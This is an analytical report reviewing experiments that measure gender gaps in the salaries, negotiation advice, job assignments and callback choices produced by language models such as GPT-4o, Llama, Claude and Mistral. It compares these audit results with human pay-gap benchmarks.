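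Four models remained without GPT-3.5, which had been retired. The table gives the effects as percentages of the average salary for the original female versions. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Model and role | Gap, all 2,484 résumés | Gap, 300 résumés | Name, honorific and pronouns | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, regular | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.4* | 1.0 |
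| GPT-4o-mini, senior | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.2* | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek, regular | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek, senior | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5* | 1.5 |
| Llama, regular | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama, senior | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Mistral, regular | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Mistral, senior | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.5* | 2.9 |

The wording raised the salary in all eight cases. The name, honorific and pronouns had a significant effect in only four, where they accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. Averaged over the eight cases, their effect was about 0.8%, and the effect of the wording was about 1.8%. For GPT-4o-mini, there is no sign that a male name raised the salary.

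These shares are rough. With 300 résumés, the test can easily miss an effect of half a percent, so the asterisks don't show that names had no effect. The researchers also accessed some models through different services than in the main experiment, which may be one reason the gaps for Llama and Mistral were larger this time.

In an earlier regression in the same paper, the phrases in the main data explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the gap. The effect of wording would have been easy to miss with this check alone, because every male version drew its opening adjective from a list that included "decisive" and "ambitious", and every female version from a list that included "caring" and "gentle". The regression could compare men described as decisive with men described as ambitious, but only the crossed versions included men described as caring.

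So the deduction for the name, honorific and pronouns is a closer match to the other experiments than the 1% to 3%, which shouldn't be read as the amount a model deducts because a candidate is a woman. That deduction averages 0.8%, near the 0.4% and 1.0% that Nghiem and colleagues found with names and biographies.

It is less clear whether the wording should count as part of the gender gap. Keita and colleagues included it because people tend to describe women as warm and men as forceful, for example in letters of recommendation. If models assign lower salaries to candidates described as "supportive" than to those described as "strong", women will get lower salaries on average, even if the model isn't given their names or genders.

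But some of the phrases describe different jobs. The male list of leadership roles includes "board committee chair" and "senior manager", and the female list includes "team lead" and "people manager". An unbiased recruiter could reasonably expect a board committee chair to earn more. The experiment also gives every woman feminine wording and every man masculine wording, while real résumés overlap far more. A language model generated the phrases, and the researchers didn't ask human readers how gendered they seem. The wording effect is therefore probably larger than the one real applicants face, though nobody has measured by how much.

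### A large experiment that found no gap

In *When AI Sets Wages*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai (2025) found no gender gap. They collected 60,000 profiles from a freelancing platform, covering accounting, programming, data analysis, graphic design, social media marketing and virtual assistance. They removed names and other signs of gender, then added a sentence such as "Hi! My name is Emma" or "Hi! My name is Liam", using the most common names in the freelancer's country. Eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, recommended an hourly rate for each profile.

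The rates for women and men did not differ significantly in any model, type of work, level of experience or price range. The models were certainly paying attention to other personal details. When the researchers changed an American freelancer's location to the Philippines, GPT-4o's average rate dropped from $71.12 to $32.81. (The prompt did list location among the things to consider, and gender was not on the list.)

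Even an instruction to take the freelancer's gender into account and adjust the rate accordingly produced no consistent gap. The researchers found a consistent gap only when they stated that men charge much more for this kind of work and told the model to price them higher. GPT-4o then recommended $44.35 for men and $37.03 for women, or about 83 cents for women for every dollar for men. When they reversed the claim, it recommended $45.56 for women and $37.29 for men.

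The sample was probably large enough to detect a gap of 2% or 3%. If we assume that hourly rates have a standard deviation of $20, the margin of error for the difference between women and men over 60,000 profiles is about 23 cents, or 0.6% of a $40 rate. For one type of work, with 10,000 profiles, the margin is about 1.4%. A gap as small as GPT-3.5's in the biography experiment could have gone undetected.

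The gender cue may also have been too weak. One greeting in a long profile is easier to overlook than "Mrs." and "she/her" beside a name at the top of a page, and in the MIT experiment pronouns had more effect than names. Each country also had only one name per gender, so the result for American profiles depends entirely on the names Emma and Liam.

Cohen and colleagues' use of newer models doesn't explain why they found no gap. One of their eight models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the four in which Born and colleagues found significantly higher salary targets for men. Born and colleagues asked for negotiation advice rather than a pay offer, so the same model can evidently treat women and men alike in one salary task and differently in another. The tasks also differed in the cue, the occupations and the use of hourly pay, among other things, so it's hard to tell what made the difference.

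*LLM bias in salary recommendations across gender, age, and nationality* (Potipiti, 2026), a dataset from Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, may provide more evidence, but its description reports no findings. Potipiti generated artificial candidates and jobs, matched every candidate with every job, and asked models in the role of compensation analysts to propose a competitive salary. Female and male candidates therefore have the same mix of jobs but not necessarily the same qualifications, so an analysis would need to check that they are equally experienced.

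None of the experiments with published results includes the strongest models available in late 2026. The table lists those results. Negative gaps favor women.

| Study | Models | What changes with gender | Unit of averaging | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT experiment | Seven, from 2023 and early 2024 | First name or pronouns | All 24 fields; one field | Under 3% over all fields; 11% in the field with the largest gap |
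| Nghiem and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B | First name | 16 occupations, ignoring direction | 0.1% and 0.4% without biographies; 0.4% and 1.0% with them |
| Keita and colleagues, main experiment | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Name, honorific, pronouns and wording | 2,484 résumés | 1.0% to 2.8% |
| Keita and colleagues, crossed versions | The same without GPT-3.5 | Name, honorific and pronouns | 300 résumés | −0.4% to 2.0% |
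| Cohen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini | First name in a greeting | 60,000 freelancer profiles | None significant |
| Born and colleagues (negotiation advice) | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | First name and pronouns | 20,000 answers per model | $1,594 to $15,915 |

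## Salary advice given to men and women

Language models often advise a man to ask for a higher salary than a woman with the same qualifications. The advice depends partly on how hard the candidate should bargain, so a gap in advice isn't quite the same as a gap in offers.

### What a requested salary contains

A simple way to write the advice is

request = expected pay × (1 + bargaining margin)

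Suppose a model expects a job to pay Emily and Jacob $100,000 each, but advises Emily to ask for 10% more than that and Jacob to ask for 20% more. Emily would request $110,000 and Jacob $120,000, so her request would be 8.3% lower. Another model could arrive at the same two figures by expecting the job to pay Emily about $91,700 and Jacob $100,000, and advising both to ask for 20% more.

A gap in requests may also lead to a smaller gap in pay, or none. If the employer offers both candidates $100,000 and then settles halfway between that and their requests, Emily gets $105,000 and Jacob $110,000, so the gap shrinks to 4.5%. An employer with a fixed pay scale would pay them the same, whatever they asked for. None of the experiments on advice followed candidates into a negotiation. Born and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite decades of research in which people's expectations before a negotiation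 affected how they bargained and what they got.

### The candidate's question and the employer's

Geiger and colleagues had ChatGPT advise both Google's new hire and the hiring manager, which allows a direct comparison of advice with offers. The job is for a program manager in the San Francisco Bay Area. The graduate states their pronouns, while the manager simply calls the candidate "he" or "she". The researchers also varied the university and degree subject, and in June 2024 they sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT. These are the differences between the mean recommendations:

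| Version of ChatGPT | Men's figure minus women's, candidate asking | Men's figure minus women's, employer asking | Candidate's figure minus employer's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | $847 | $331 | $4,321 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | $783 | −$339 | $13,369 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $1,324 | $132 | $22,907 |
| GPT-4o | $809 | −$551 | $22,357 |

When the candidate asked, all four versions recommended higher salaries for men, by an average of $941. The gaps between the median recommendations were 0.6% to 1.1% of the salary. When the employer asked, the average recommendation was $107 higher for women.

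GPT-4o's gap looks much larger in medians than in means because the models mostly answered in steps of $5,000. Its median recommendation was $140,000 for "he/him" candidates and $135,000 for "she/her" candidates, a gap of 3.6%, while the means differed by about 0.6%.

Geiger and colleagues report no significant difference between "he" and "she" in the employer's prompt for any version, but they adjusted each p-value for 48 comparisons and then still required it to be below 0.0005, a very strict threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.05, two of the adjusted results are significant. In both, the salaries were higher for women, by $339 in the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and by $551 in GPT-4o. The other two versions gave men slightly more, so the employer's prompt shows no consistent gender gap.

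One would expect this pattern if the models valued women and men about equally but advised women to bargain a little less hard. However, one prompt states gender deliberately ("My pronouns are she/her"), while the other mentions it only in passing ("She has a bachelor's degree"). Geiger and colleagues think the models treat the two cues differently, which could explain the results without any difference in bargaining. A prompt in which the employer states the candidate's pronouns just as explicitly would help separate these explanations.

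A candidate who didn't mention pronouns received the lowest average recommendation from all four versions, so a woman would not have gained by leaving hers out. In both versions of GPT-3.5, stating "she/her" raised the average by more than $2,300 compared with not mentioning pronouns, and stating "he/him" raised it by more than $3,100. Two of the four versions advised candidates who gave "they/them" to ask for more than men.

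Most of the other changes to the prompt affected the advice far more than gender did. The salaries GPT-4o recommended were $30,426 higher on average than those from the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. GPT-4o's recommendations for women were about $29,000 higher than GPT-3.5's for men. At the time, ChatGPT switched free users from GPT-4o to that version of GPT-3.5 after about ten questions in three hours, so the advice they got could depend on how much they had recently used ChatGPT.

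The rise from the oldest version to GPT-4o was even larger, at $34,028. (The paper's text gives about $20,000, but the larger figure, from one of its tables, fits its separate comparison of candidates' and employers' prompts.)

Degree subject and university also had large effects. Averaged over the four versions and both prompts, suggested salaries were $18,549 higher for computer science graduates than for history graduates. They were $11,565 higher for Harvard graduates than for graduates of the University of Phoenix's online program. In GPT-4o, even a degree from Hogwarts, the school of magic in the Harry Potter books, added $2,191 compared with naming no university, more than twice the gap between men and women.

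These comparisons put the gender gap in proportion, but it can still do harm. Employers have some reason to pay computer scientists more than historians, but no such reason to pay men more than women. A change of model affects women and men alike, whereas the gender gap favored men in every version when candidates asked.

### Advice in five fields

The Google experiment covers one job at one company. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tests salary advice in business administration, engineering, law, medicine and the social sciences. The user says "I am a female" or "I am a male", names a junior or senior specialist position in Denver, and asks what salary to request as an initial offer. The researchers chose Denver because its employers are more varied than the Bay Area's. They report salary results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B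 and Qwen 2.5 Plus, each of which answered every version of the question 30 times.

Few people start a conversation with a chatbot by stating their sex. But Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that chatbots increasingly retain information from earlier conversations, so the model may already have this information when someone asks about pay.

According to TNW's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025), a study found that ChatGPT advised women to ask for substantially lower salaries than men in various cases. The gaps were largest in law and medicine, followed by business administration and engineering, while the advice in the social sciences was nearly identical for men and women.

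The paper's most prominent statistic combines gender with ethnicity and migration status, so it doesn't measure the gender gap. Two groups received significantly different advice in 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%), while chance alone would produce about 20 such results. Some comparisons were between two of four ethnic groups, and others were between expatriates, migrants and refugees. Only one comparison in ten for each job was between a man and a woman, or 40 in all, so at least 71 of the 111 significant differences must concern ethnicity or migration.

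The experiment is also too small to detect gaps like those in ChatGPT's advice about the Google job, unless a model's answers hardly vary. If the answers for one job have a standard deviation of 10% of the salary, the margin of error on the gap is about 5% with 30 answers per group. The experiment would usually miss a gap of 1%, so the similar advice to men and women in the social sciences doesn't rule out a small gap there.

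The broad job titles may have contributed to the larger gaps in law and medicine. A "Senior Specialist in Medicine" could be a surgeon, a pediatrician or an administrator at a drug company, jobs with very different salaries. If a model more often associates the title with surgery for men and pediatrics for women, it would advise men to ask for far more, even if the prompts differed only in gender and it gave male and female surgeons the same advice. The experiment can't confirm this because the researchers told the models to reply only with a dollar figure, which doesn't show which job a model assumed. Naming the specialty in the prompt would test this explanation.

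The same researchers found much less bias when pay wasn't involved. They told models to answer multiple-choice questions as a woman, a man or a member of another group, and accuracy differed significantly in only 5 of 720 comparisons. When a user asked whether an answer was correct, the models accepted women's answers more often than men's in every comparison where the sexes differed significantly, even when the answers were wrong. These differences ran in the opposite direction from those in the salary advice.

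The best-known result attributed to this study comes from a different model, ChatGPT's o3, which suggested that a woman ask for $280,000 and a man for $400,000, or 70 cents on the dollar. TNW published screenshots credited to Ivan Yamshchikov, a co-author of the study. TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report* presented the two answers alongside the study's own tests and described the job as a medical specialist in Denver.

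The paper doesn't list o3 among its models. The example shows that two users can receive very different advice, but a single pair of answers is weak evidence of o3's average gender gap, especially when the job title is so ambiguous.

### Advice to experienced managers

Born and colleagues collected far more answers and used more recent models. In their first study, which was exploratory, they made 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice. They based the prompts on how mid-career and senior professionals had used an AI negotiation coach in executive courses at two US universities. Each candidate stated their gender, was 35 or 45 years old, and worked as a marketing manager, a computer and information systems manager, or a management consultant. The models recommended higher salaries to men than to women in all six combinations of age and occupation. The average difference was $2,408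 (95% confidence interval: $2,097 to $2,720).

The second study was preregistered, with its hypotheses and planned analysis recorded before data collection. It used 80,000 requests, split equally among Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. This time first names and pronouns signaled gender, and all the names were typical of White Americans. The models recommended a target salary and a range, and all four gave men significantly higher targets. The average gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude.

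The models also gave men wider ranges. Claude's averaged $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women, and GPT-5.4-mini's averaged $57,618 and $55,093. Born and colleagues interpret this as encouraging men to consider a wider set of outcomes. Part of the difference may arise because a range of 20% on either side of the target is wider in dollars when the target is higher. Claude's average range was 11.4% narrower for women. Its lower targets for women would fully account for this if its average target for men were about $140,000. If that average was higher, women's ranges were narrower than their lower targets would explain.

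The models also ranked remote work, parental leave and flexible hours as higher priorities for women, and stock options, relocation assistance and severance pay as higher priorities for men. A lower salary target for a woman might therefore reflect a different mix of pay and benefits rather than a lower estimate of what employers would pay her.

Born and colleagues report the gaps in dollars, and their size in percent depends on the average target for men. The table converts them for three possible averages:

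| Gap | If men's target averages $120,000 | If $160,000 | If $200,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B, $1,594 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| First study, $2,408 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, $15,915 | 13.3% | 9.9% | 8.0% |

All three occupations in the first study belong to the US occupational group for management, business and finance. Women who worked full time in that group earned 20.6% less than men in the third quarter of 2026. Claude's gap is probably smaller, because it would be that large only if Claude's targets for men averaged about $77,000, which is implausible for experienced managers with a recommended range about $60,000 wide. The US figure also covers many other occupations and includes differences in experience, which the experiment holds constant.

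Claude's advice looks much less favorable when compared with an adjusted pay gap. In Blau and Kahn's regression, a gap of about 8% in hourly pay remained after accounting for occupation, industry and experience. Claude's gap is at least that large unless the salaries it suggested to men averaged more than about $190,000. Llama's gap is far smaller at any plausible salary. Both models' gaps are in what candidates ask for, and they would lead to equal gaps in pay only if employers agreed to every request.

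### Why a pooled average misleads

The gap pooled over the four models is $5,820, but Born and colleagues stress the direction of the gap and the results for each model, because the size varies greatly between models and the average depends on how much weight each one gets.

The pooled gap depends heavily on Claude. Each model gave the same number of answers, so the pooled gap is close to a simple average of the four models' gaps, and Claude accounts for about 68% of their sum. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini average about $2,900 and that neither has a gap above about $4,200. Three of the four models therefore have gaps well below the average. Leaving Claude out lowers the average to about $2,500, and counting it twice raises it to about $7,800.

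The narrow confidence interval for the pooled gap, $5,547 to $6,092, reflects only chance variation in the answers from these four models under this design. It does not show how large the gap would be in a fifth model. That gap could easily fall outside the interval, as the gaps in all four of these models do.

The dollar gaps differ tenfold across models partly because some models' answers vary more than others'. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the answers gives Cohen's d, which ranges from 0.14 to 0.56, a fourfold spread. If the answers roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen target for a man would be higher than one for a woman about 54% of the time in the model with the weakest effect and 65% in the model with the strongest, where many women would still receive higher targets than many men.

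A single "model pay gap" in salary advice therefore makes little sense. An average could still be useful for estimating the effect on everyone who asks for advice, but it should weight each model by how many people ask it about pay, because equal weights assume that a quarter of candidates use Llama.

Nobody yet knows why Claude's gap was ten times Llama's. Born and colleagues say their experiment can't show whether the differences come from the original training text, later training on human feedback, or the instructions and settings that shape each reply. They also caution against treating the results as a fixed ranking of providers, because companies often update their models.

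These experiments also don't show whether the gap is growing. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was at least $1,594, larger than any gap between men and women in the four older versions of ChatGPT. But it was advising experienced managers, while the older versions were advising a new graduate about a job at Google. Giving both generations of models the same prompts would show whether the models themselves have changed.

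## Invented workers and recommended jobs

Name-swap experiments don't measure the sorting of women and men into different jobs, because they give both the same occupation. Yet in Blau and Kahn's data, differences in occupation and industry accounted for about half of the raw US gap. A model could add to this sorting, for example by describing every engineer as a man or by assigning women to the worse-paid of two jobs. To measure this effect, researchers have to let the model match people to jobs.

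### Equal pay within invented occupations

Van der Linden and colleagues let four models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium) choose the gender and salary of each invented worker in 41 US occupations. They reported over 1.5 million profiles in total, but their figures per occupation add up to about 1.27 million.

Within an occupation, the invented women and men earned almost the same. In BLS data, the median gap across occupations was $7,592 a year in men's favor. The gap was $750 for Gemini and $0 for the other three models. A figure caption in the same paper gives slightly different medians, about $7,000 for the US and $0 for all four models. Male software developers in the US earn about $14,000 a year more than female ones, but three of the four models gave both the same salary. If the models filled in the profile fields in the order the paper lists them, they wrote the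 worker's gender before the salary, and it had little effect on the salary within an occupation.

These medians cover between 11 and 24 of the 41 occupations, depending on the model. The BLS publishes earnings by gender for only 25 of them, because it withholds estimates for small groups of workers. The models also often invented only women or only men for an occupation, which leaves no gap to calculate. The occupations excluded for this reason are the ones with the most extreme sorting by gender.

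Some of the remaining gaps may be based on very few profiles. If 99% of the 1,000 workers DeepSeek invented for an occupation were women, its figure for men would come from 10 profiles. The means can also differ slightly when the median gap is $0, so the result is compatible with the gaps of about 1% or less that Nghiem and colleagues found by swapping names.

### Who gets which job

The models divided the jobs between men and women far more unevenly. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same gender and Gemini 89%.

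Van der Linden and colleagues also measured the mix with entropy. If p is the share of women in an occupation, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when half the workers in an occupation are women and 0 when they all have the same gender. The average over occupations was 0.66 in the real workforce, 0.45 for Gemini, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.15 for Mistral. An occupation split 83 to 17 has an entropy of 0.66, and one split 98 to 2 has an entropy of about 0.15.

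Much of this exaggerates real patterns. The models invented too many male truck drivers, construction workers and electricians, and too many female nurses, childcare workers and housekeepers. But in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the models reversed the real majority, and in 20 of those they made a mostly male occupation mostly female. Women are 23% of US chefs, but every model invented mostly female chefs. Three models also invented mostly female doctors and mostly female chemists. Gemini had the most reversals, including software developers (85% women, compared with 20% in reality) and engineers (78%, compared with 15%).

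It is less clear whether the models invent too many women overall. The researchers describe women as modestly overrepresented on average, but their pooled regression estimates women's share at 6.1 percentage points below the real figure in a typical occupation. In separate regressions for each model, the estimate was above the real share for three models and below it only for Gemini. The three positive differences were not statistically significant in a simpler version of those regressions.

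Pay depends more on which occupations the women are in. A hypothetical model could invent equal numbers of software developers at $130,000, nurses at $90,000, truck drivers at $55,000 and housekeepers at $35,000, and pay women and men the same within each occupation. If all the developers and drivers are men and all the nurses and housekeepers are women, men average $92,500 and women $62,500, or 68 cents for every dollar men earn. If the developers are women too, women average $85,000 and men $55,000, so women earn $1.55 for every dollar men earn.

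Van der Linden and colleagues don't report an overall gap of this kind. It could be calculated from their raw profiles, which they describe as public. For each model, the averages for women and men would be

W = Σ nⱼfⱼWⱼ / Σ nⱼfⱼ

M = Σ nⱼ(1 − fⱼ)Mⱼ / Σ nⱼ(1 − fⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of Americans who work in occupation j, fⱼ is the share of the model's workers in that occupation who are women, and Wⱼ and Mⱼ are the average salaries the model gives those women and men. The human figure would use the real shares and earnings in the same 41 occupations instead of the national ratio, because the researchers chose the occupations to match earlier studies of image search, not to represent the workforce.

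Leaving out the weights nⱼ could distort the result badly. All four models overestimated the pay of chief executives, from 132% above the BLS median for GPT-4 to 1,425% for Gemini. Suppose the real median is $130,000 and workers in the other 40 occupations all earn $60,000. Gemini's figure for chief executives would then be nearly $2 million. If every occupation counts equally, half of all workers are men, and every chief executive is a man, then men average about $154,000. Women would earn 39 cents for every dollar men earn, because of a single occupation that employs few people.

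### Whether later training adds women

The reversals may come partly from post-training, the stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested this in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, using OLMo 3, a small model whose developer publishes a copy from each stage. They asked four copies for 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying gender, then used another model to label each worker as female, male or unclear.

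The odds that an invented worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of post-training as in the base model, which had none. They were 2.77 times as high after the second stage and 3.14 times as high after the third. An odds ratio of 3.14 raises a 50% share of women to 76%, but a 1% share only to 3%. Post-training can therefore make a balanced occupation mostly female and leave carpentry almost entirely male, which is roughly the pattern among the invented workers.

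Post-training can't be the only cause, because the base model already assumed more women than the BLS counts in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered. The base model also doesn't follow instructions, so they had to word its prompt differently, and part of the jump at the first stage may reflect the wording. The texts used in that stage don't explain the increase either. Words for women were only 7.7% more common in them than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. The stories had no salaries, so the effect of post-training on an overall pay gap is unknown.

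### Choosing a woman or a man for a real job

When a language model chooses whom to interview, someone might miss out on a job, which doesn't happen when it invents a female engineer. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six open models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal. For each advertisement, the model had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". About 36% of the advertisements gave a salary range, so the researchers could compare the wages of the jobs for which a model chose women with those for which it chose men.

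In the table, a positive wage gap means that the jobs for which the model chose men paid more:

| Model | Women chosen | Women chosen with "Mr." and "Ms." in reverse order | Wage gap, model's own choices (log points) | Wage gap at equal callback rates (log points) | Pay ratio at equal callback rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | −20 | 84 | 43 cents |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 0 | 14 | 87 cents |
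| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 4 | 9 | 91 cents |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 16 | 9 | 91 cents |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | −14 | −15 | 116 cents |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 23 | 65 | 52 cents |

The callback rates are weak evidence of the models' preferences. Ministral chose a woman for 1.4% of the jobs when the candidates were in one order and 99.9% when the order was reversed. Only Llama 3.1 and Qwen had nearly the same rate in both orders.

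Such lopsided rates also make the wage gaps hard to compare. Ministral chose women mostly because the advertisement explicitly asked for one. The few jobs it gave to women happened to pay more, but that doesn't show how the model would divide up the rest. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi therefore looked at the probability each model assigned to "Ms." for each advertisement. Normally the model picks a woman when that probability is above about one half. They moved the cutoff until the model chose a woman for exactly half of the advertisements, the half with the highest probabilities. This changed Ministral's gap from 20 log points in women's favor to 84 in men's.

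Equalizing the callback rates explains only part of the change in the table. At Llama 3.1's original callback rate, the gap was 4 log points based on its written answers and about 9 based on its probabilities. The larger figure describes the model's tendencies, while the 4 log points are the gap an employer would have got by following its answers.

The gap comes entirely from women and men being chosen for different jobs. Each employer had set the wage before the model saw the advertisement, so a woman and a man chosen for the same job would earn the same.

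Some of this sorting follows familiar gender patterns across occupations. Llama 3.1 chose women for 31% of jobs in construction and extraction and for 50% in personal care and service. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi compared jobs within the same occupation and state, the jobs it chose women for paid slightly more than those it chose men for. This difference disappeared when they also controlled for features such as full-time or part-time work. Llama 3.1's raw wage gap thus came from choosing women more often in lower-paying occupations or states, not from choosing them for the lower-paying jobs within those groups.

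Differences between occupations probably can't explain the much larger gaps for Ministral and Gemma. The researchers measured occupational segregation with the dissimilarity index,

D = ½ Σ |wⱼ − mⱼ|

where wⱼ and mⱼ are the shares of women's and men's callbacks that fall in occupation j. D is the share of women who would have to change occupation to match the men. At equal callback rates it was 33% for Ministral. The part of a log wage gap that arises between occupations equals D times the difference in average log pay between the occupations with too many men and those with too many women. To get 84 log points from a D of 0.33, that difference would have to be about 255 log points, meaning that the men's occupations paid roughly 13 times as much. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi attribute the gap to lower-wage occupations, but much of it more likely lies between advertisements for the same occupation,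 such as full-time jobs and internships. (The calculation is rough, because D covers all the advertisements and the wage gap only those with a salary.)

More segregation doesn't necessarily mean lower pay for women, either. Llama 3 separated women and men about as much as Ministral did, with a D of 32%, but it chose women for the better-paid jobs.

The sorting also depends on the prompt. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 to choose as a given historical figure would, the gap at equal callback rates was over 40 log points for Joan of Arc and the Wright brothers, and about zero for Nelson Mandela, Elvis Presley and Joseph Stalin. An employer wouldn't use such prompts, but this variation makes the gap of 9 log points look less like a fixed property of the model.

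These numbers don't apply directly to the United States. Indian advertisements cover a different mix of jobs, and some specify a man or a woman, though removing those advertisements changed the wage results only for Ministral. Real employers also choose from the people who apply, while every job in the experiment has one woman and one man as candidates.

### Jobs recommended to women and men

A model can affect sorting before anyone applies, by suggesting which jobs to look for. In an early test, *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (Salinas, Shah and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 and Meta's first LLaMA model to suggest jobs, with average pay, for a friend who had just lost theirs. The prompts called the friend "he" or "she", and most also mentioned that they might have to return to a particular country. Both models suggested assistant and administrative jobs more often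 for women, and trades such as plumbing and welding more often for men.

Those stereotypes did not consistently lead to lower pay for women. With no country mentioned, the median pay of GPT-3.5's suggestions was $45,000 for women and $33,000 for men. One likely reason is that the model recommended driving, warehouse and delivery work more often to men. LLaMA's median was $56,000 for women and $59,000 for men. Across the 19 countries, GPT-3.5's median was higher for men in eight, higher for women in six and equal in five. LLaMA's was higher for men in 12 and higher for women in six.

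Unlike the pay in the Indian advertisements, these salaries come from the models, so gender differences in them could reflect different pay for the same job as well as different jobs. For job titles that matched BLS data, GPT-3.5 gave women and men almost equal salaries, so its differences came mostly from giving them different jobs. LLaMA's salaries for the same title differed by gender, but less than real salaries do.

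Country affected the salaries far more than gender did. For most countries, GPT-3.5's median salaries were between $85,000 and $106,000, but for Mexico they were $30,000 for men and $29,000 for women. The prompt didn't describe the friend's skills, so the models could guess from whatever else it contained.

Newer evidence on the pay of recommended jobs is limited. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) includes sample answers that suggested more senior jobs with higher median salaries to men than to women, but a few examples can't establish an average gap. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) covers career essays written by a language model. With a neutral prompt, 67.5% of both women and men got stereotypically male occupations. With a deliberately biased prompt, 93.5% of women got stereotypically female ones. The essays weren't scored for pay, but they suggest that a model doesn't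 always recommend different careers to women and men.

The models that Born and colleagues tested also gave reduced hours or part-time work a higher priority for women than for men. A woman who followed that advice could end up in a lower-paid job within the same occupation.

### Sorting and pay offers in one model

Llama 3.1 8B showed a larger gap from sorting than from a résumé experiment. Keita and colleagues found that it assigned the male versions of résumés salaries 2.2% to 2.8% higher than the female versions, or between 2 and 3 log points. In the Indian advertisements, its sorting gap was 9 log points at equal callback rates and 4 log points in its own choices.

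Log gaps can be added, so an employer that used the model both to choose candidates and to set their pay could have a total gap of 6 to 12 log points. A test that changed only the signs of gender on a résumé would detect 2 or 3 of those points. This sum is only illustrative, because the two experiments used different jobs in different countries, and Keita and colleagues changed the candidates' descriptions as well as their names.

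Sorting can also outweigh a lower offer. If a model offered women 1% less than men for the same job but chose them for jobs that paid 15 log points more, as Llama 3 8B did, women would earn about 15% more than men overall. So a small gap in a name-swap test doesn't show whether a model would raise or lower women's pay overall, or by how much.

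## Which human pay gap is the fair comparison

The closest human counterpart to a résumé experiment with a language model is the same experiment with people, in which recruiters or managers set a salary for an application with either a woman's or a man's name. Few researchers have run one, and the results disagree. Science professors in a well-known study offered the woman 12% less than the man, but a much larger replication found biases in her favor. Recruiters in a 2026 study offered women 0.3% less. Model audits typically find gaps of 1% to 3%, which are small compared with the national pay gap but larger than the gap in the 2026 study.

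### Four yardsticks

The raw national gap suits the question of whether women as a whole would earn more or less if models handled hiring and pay. It suits an audit much less well, because an audit leaves out sorting, the tendency of women and men to work in different jobs. If employers paid women 97 cents on the dollar for the same job and sorting lowered the national ratio to 84 cents, a model that copied the employers' pay decisions exactly would have a gap of 3 cents. Compared with the national gap of 16 cents, that would make the model look far fairer than the employers, even though both paid women the same.

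Comparing men and women within the same occupation removes much of the effect of their working in different occupations, and the government publishes the figures. But the gap within occupations still includes differences in hours, experience and employer, so using it as the benchmark also makes models look better than they are.

The adjusted gap, about 8% of hourly pay in Blau and Kahn's data, compares workers who are similar on paper. It also covers the whole workforce and real earnings, which no experiment does. But surveys leave out things an employer can see, and they record pay after years of raises, promotions and job changes, whereas an audit measures one offer. A gap of 2% at hiring could grow to 8% over a career even if employers' first offers were no more biased than the models'.

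Experiments with human evaluators avoid these problems. The researchers control the application, so they know that only the name differs, and the result is one salary for one candidate. The main weakness is coverage, because the existing experiments concern only laboratory managers and software engineers. Also, none of the evaluators had to pay the salaries they chose.

### Salaries that people set for matched applications

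In *Science faculty’s subtle gender biases favor male students* (2012), Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues sent 127 professors of biology, chemistry and physics a student's application to manage a laboratory. The application had a man's name for 63 professors and a woman's for 64, and the professors believed that the student would receive their feedback. They chose an average starting salary of $30,238 for the man and $26,508 for the woman, which is 12.3% less. Female professors favored the man as much as male professors did. The professors said they liked the woman more but rated her as less competent.

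The size of this gap is uncertain because the sample was small. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 19%.

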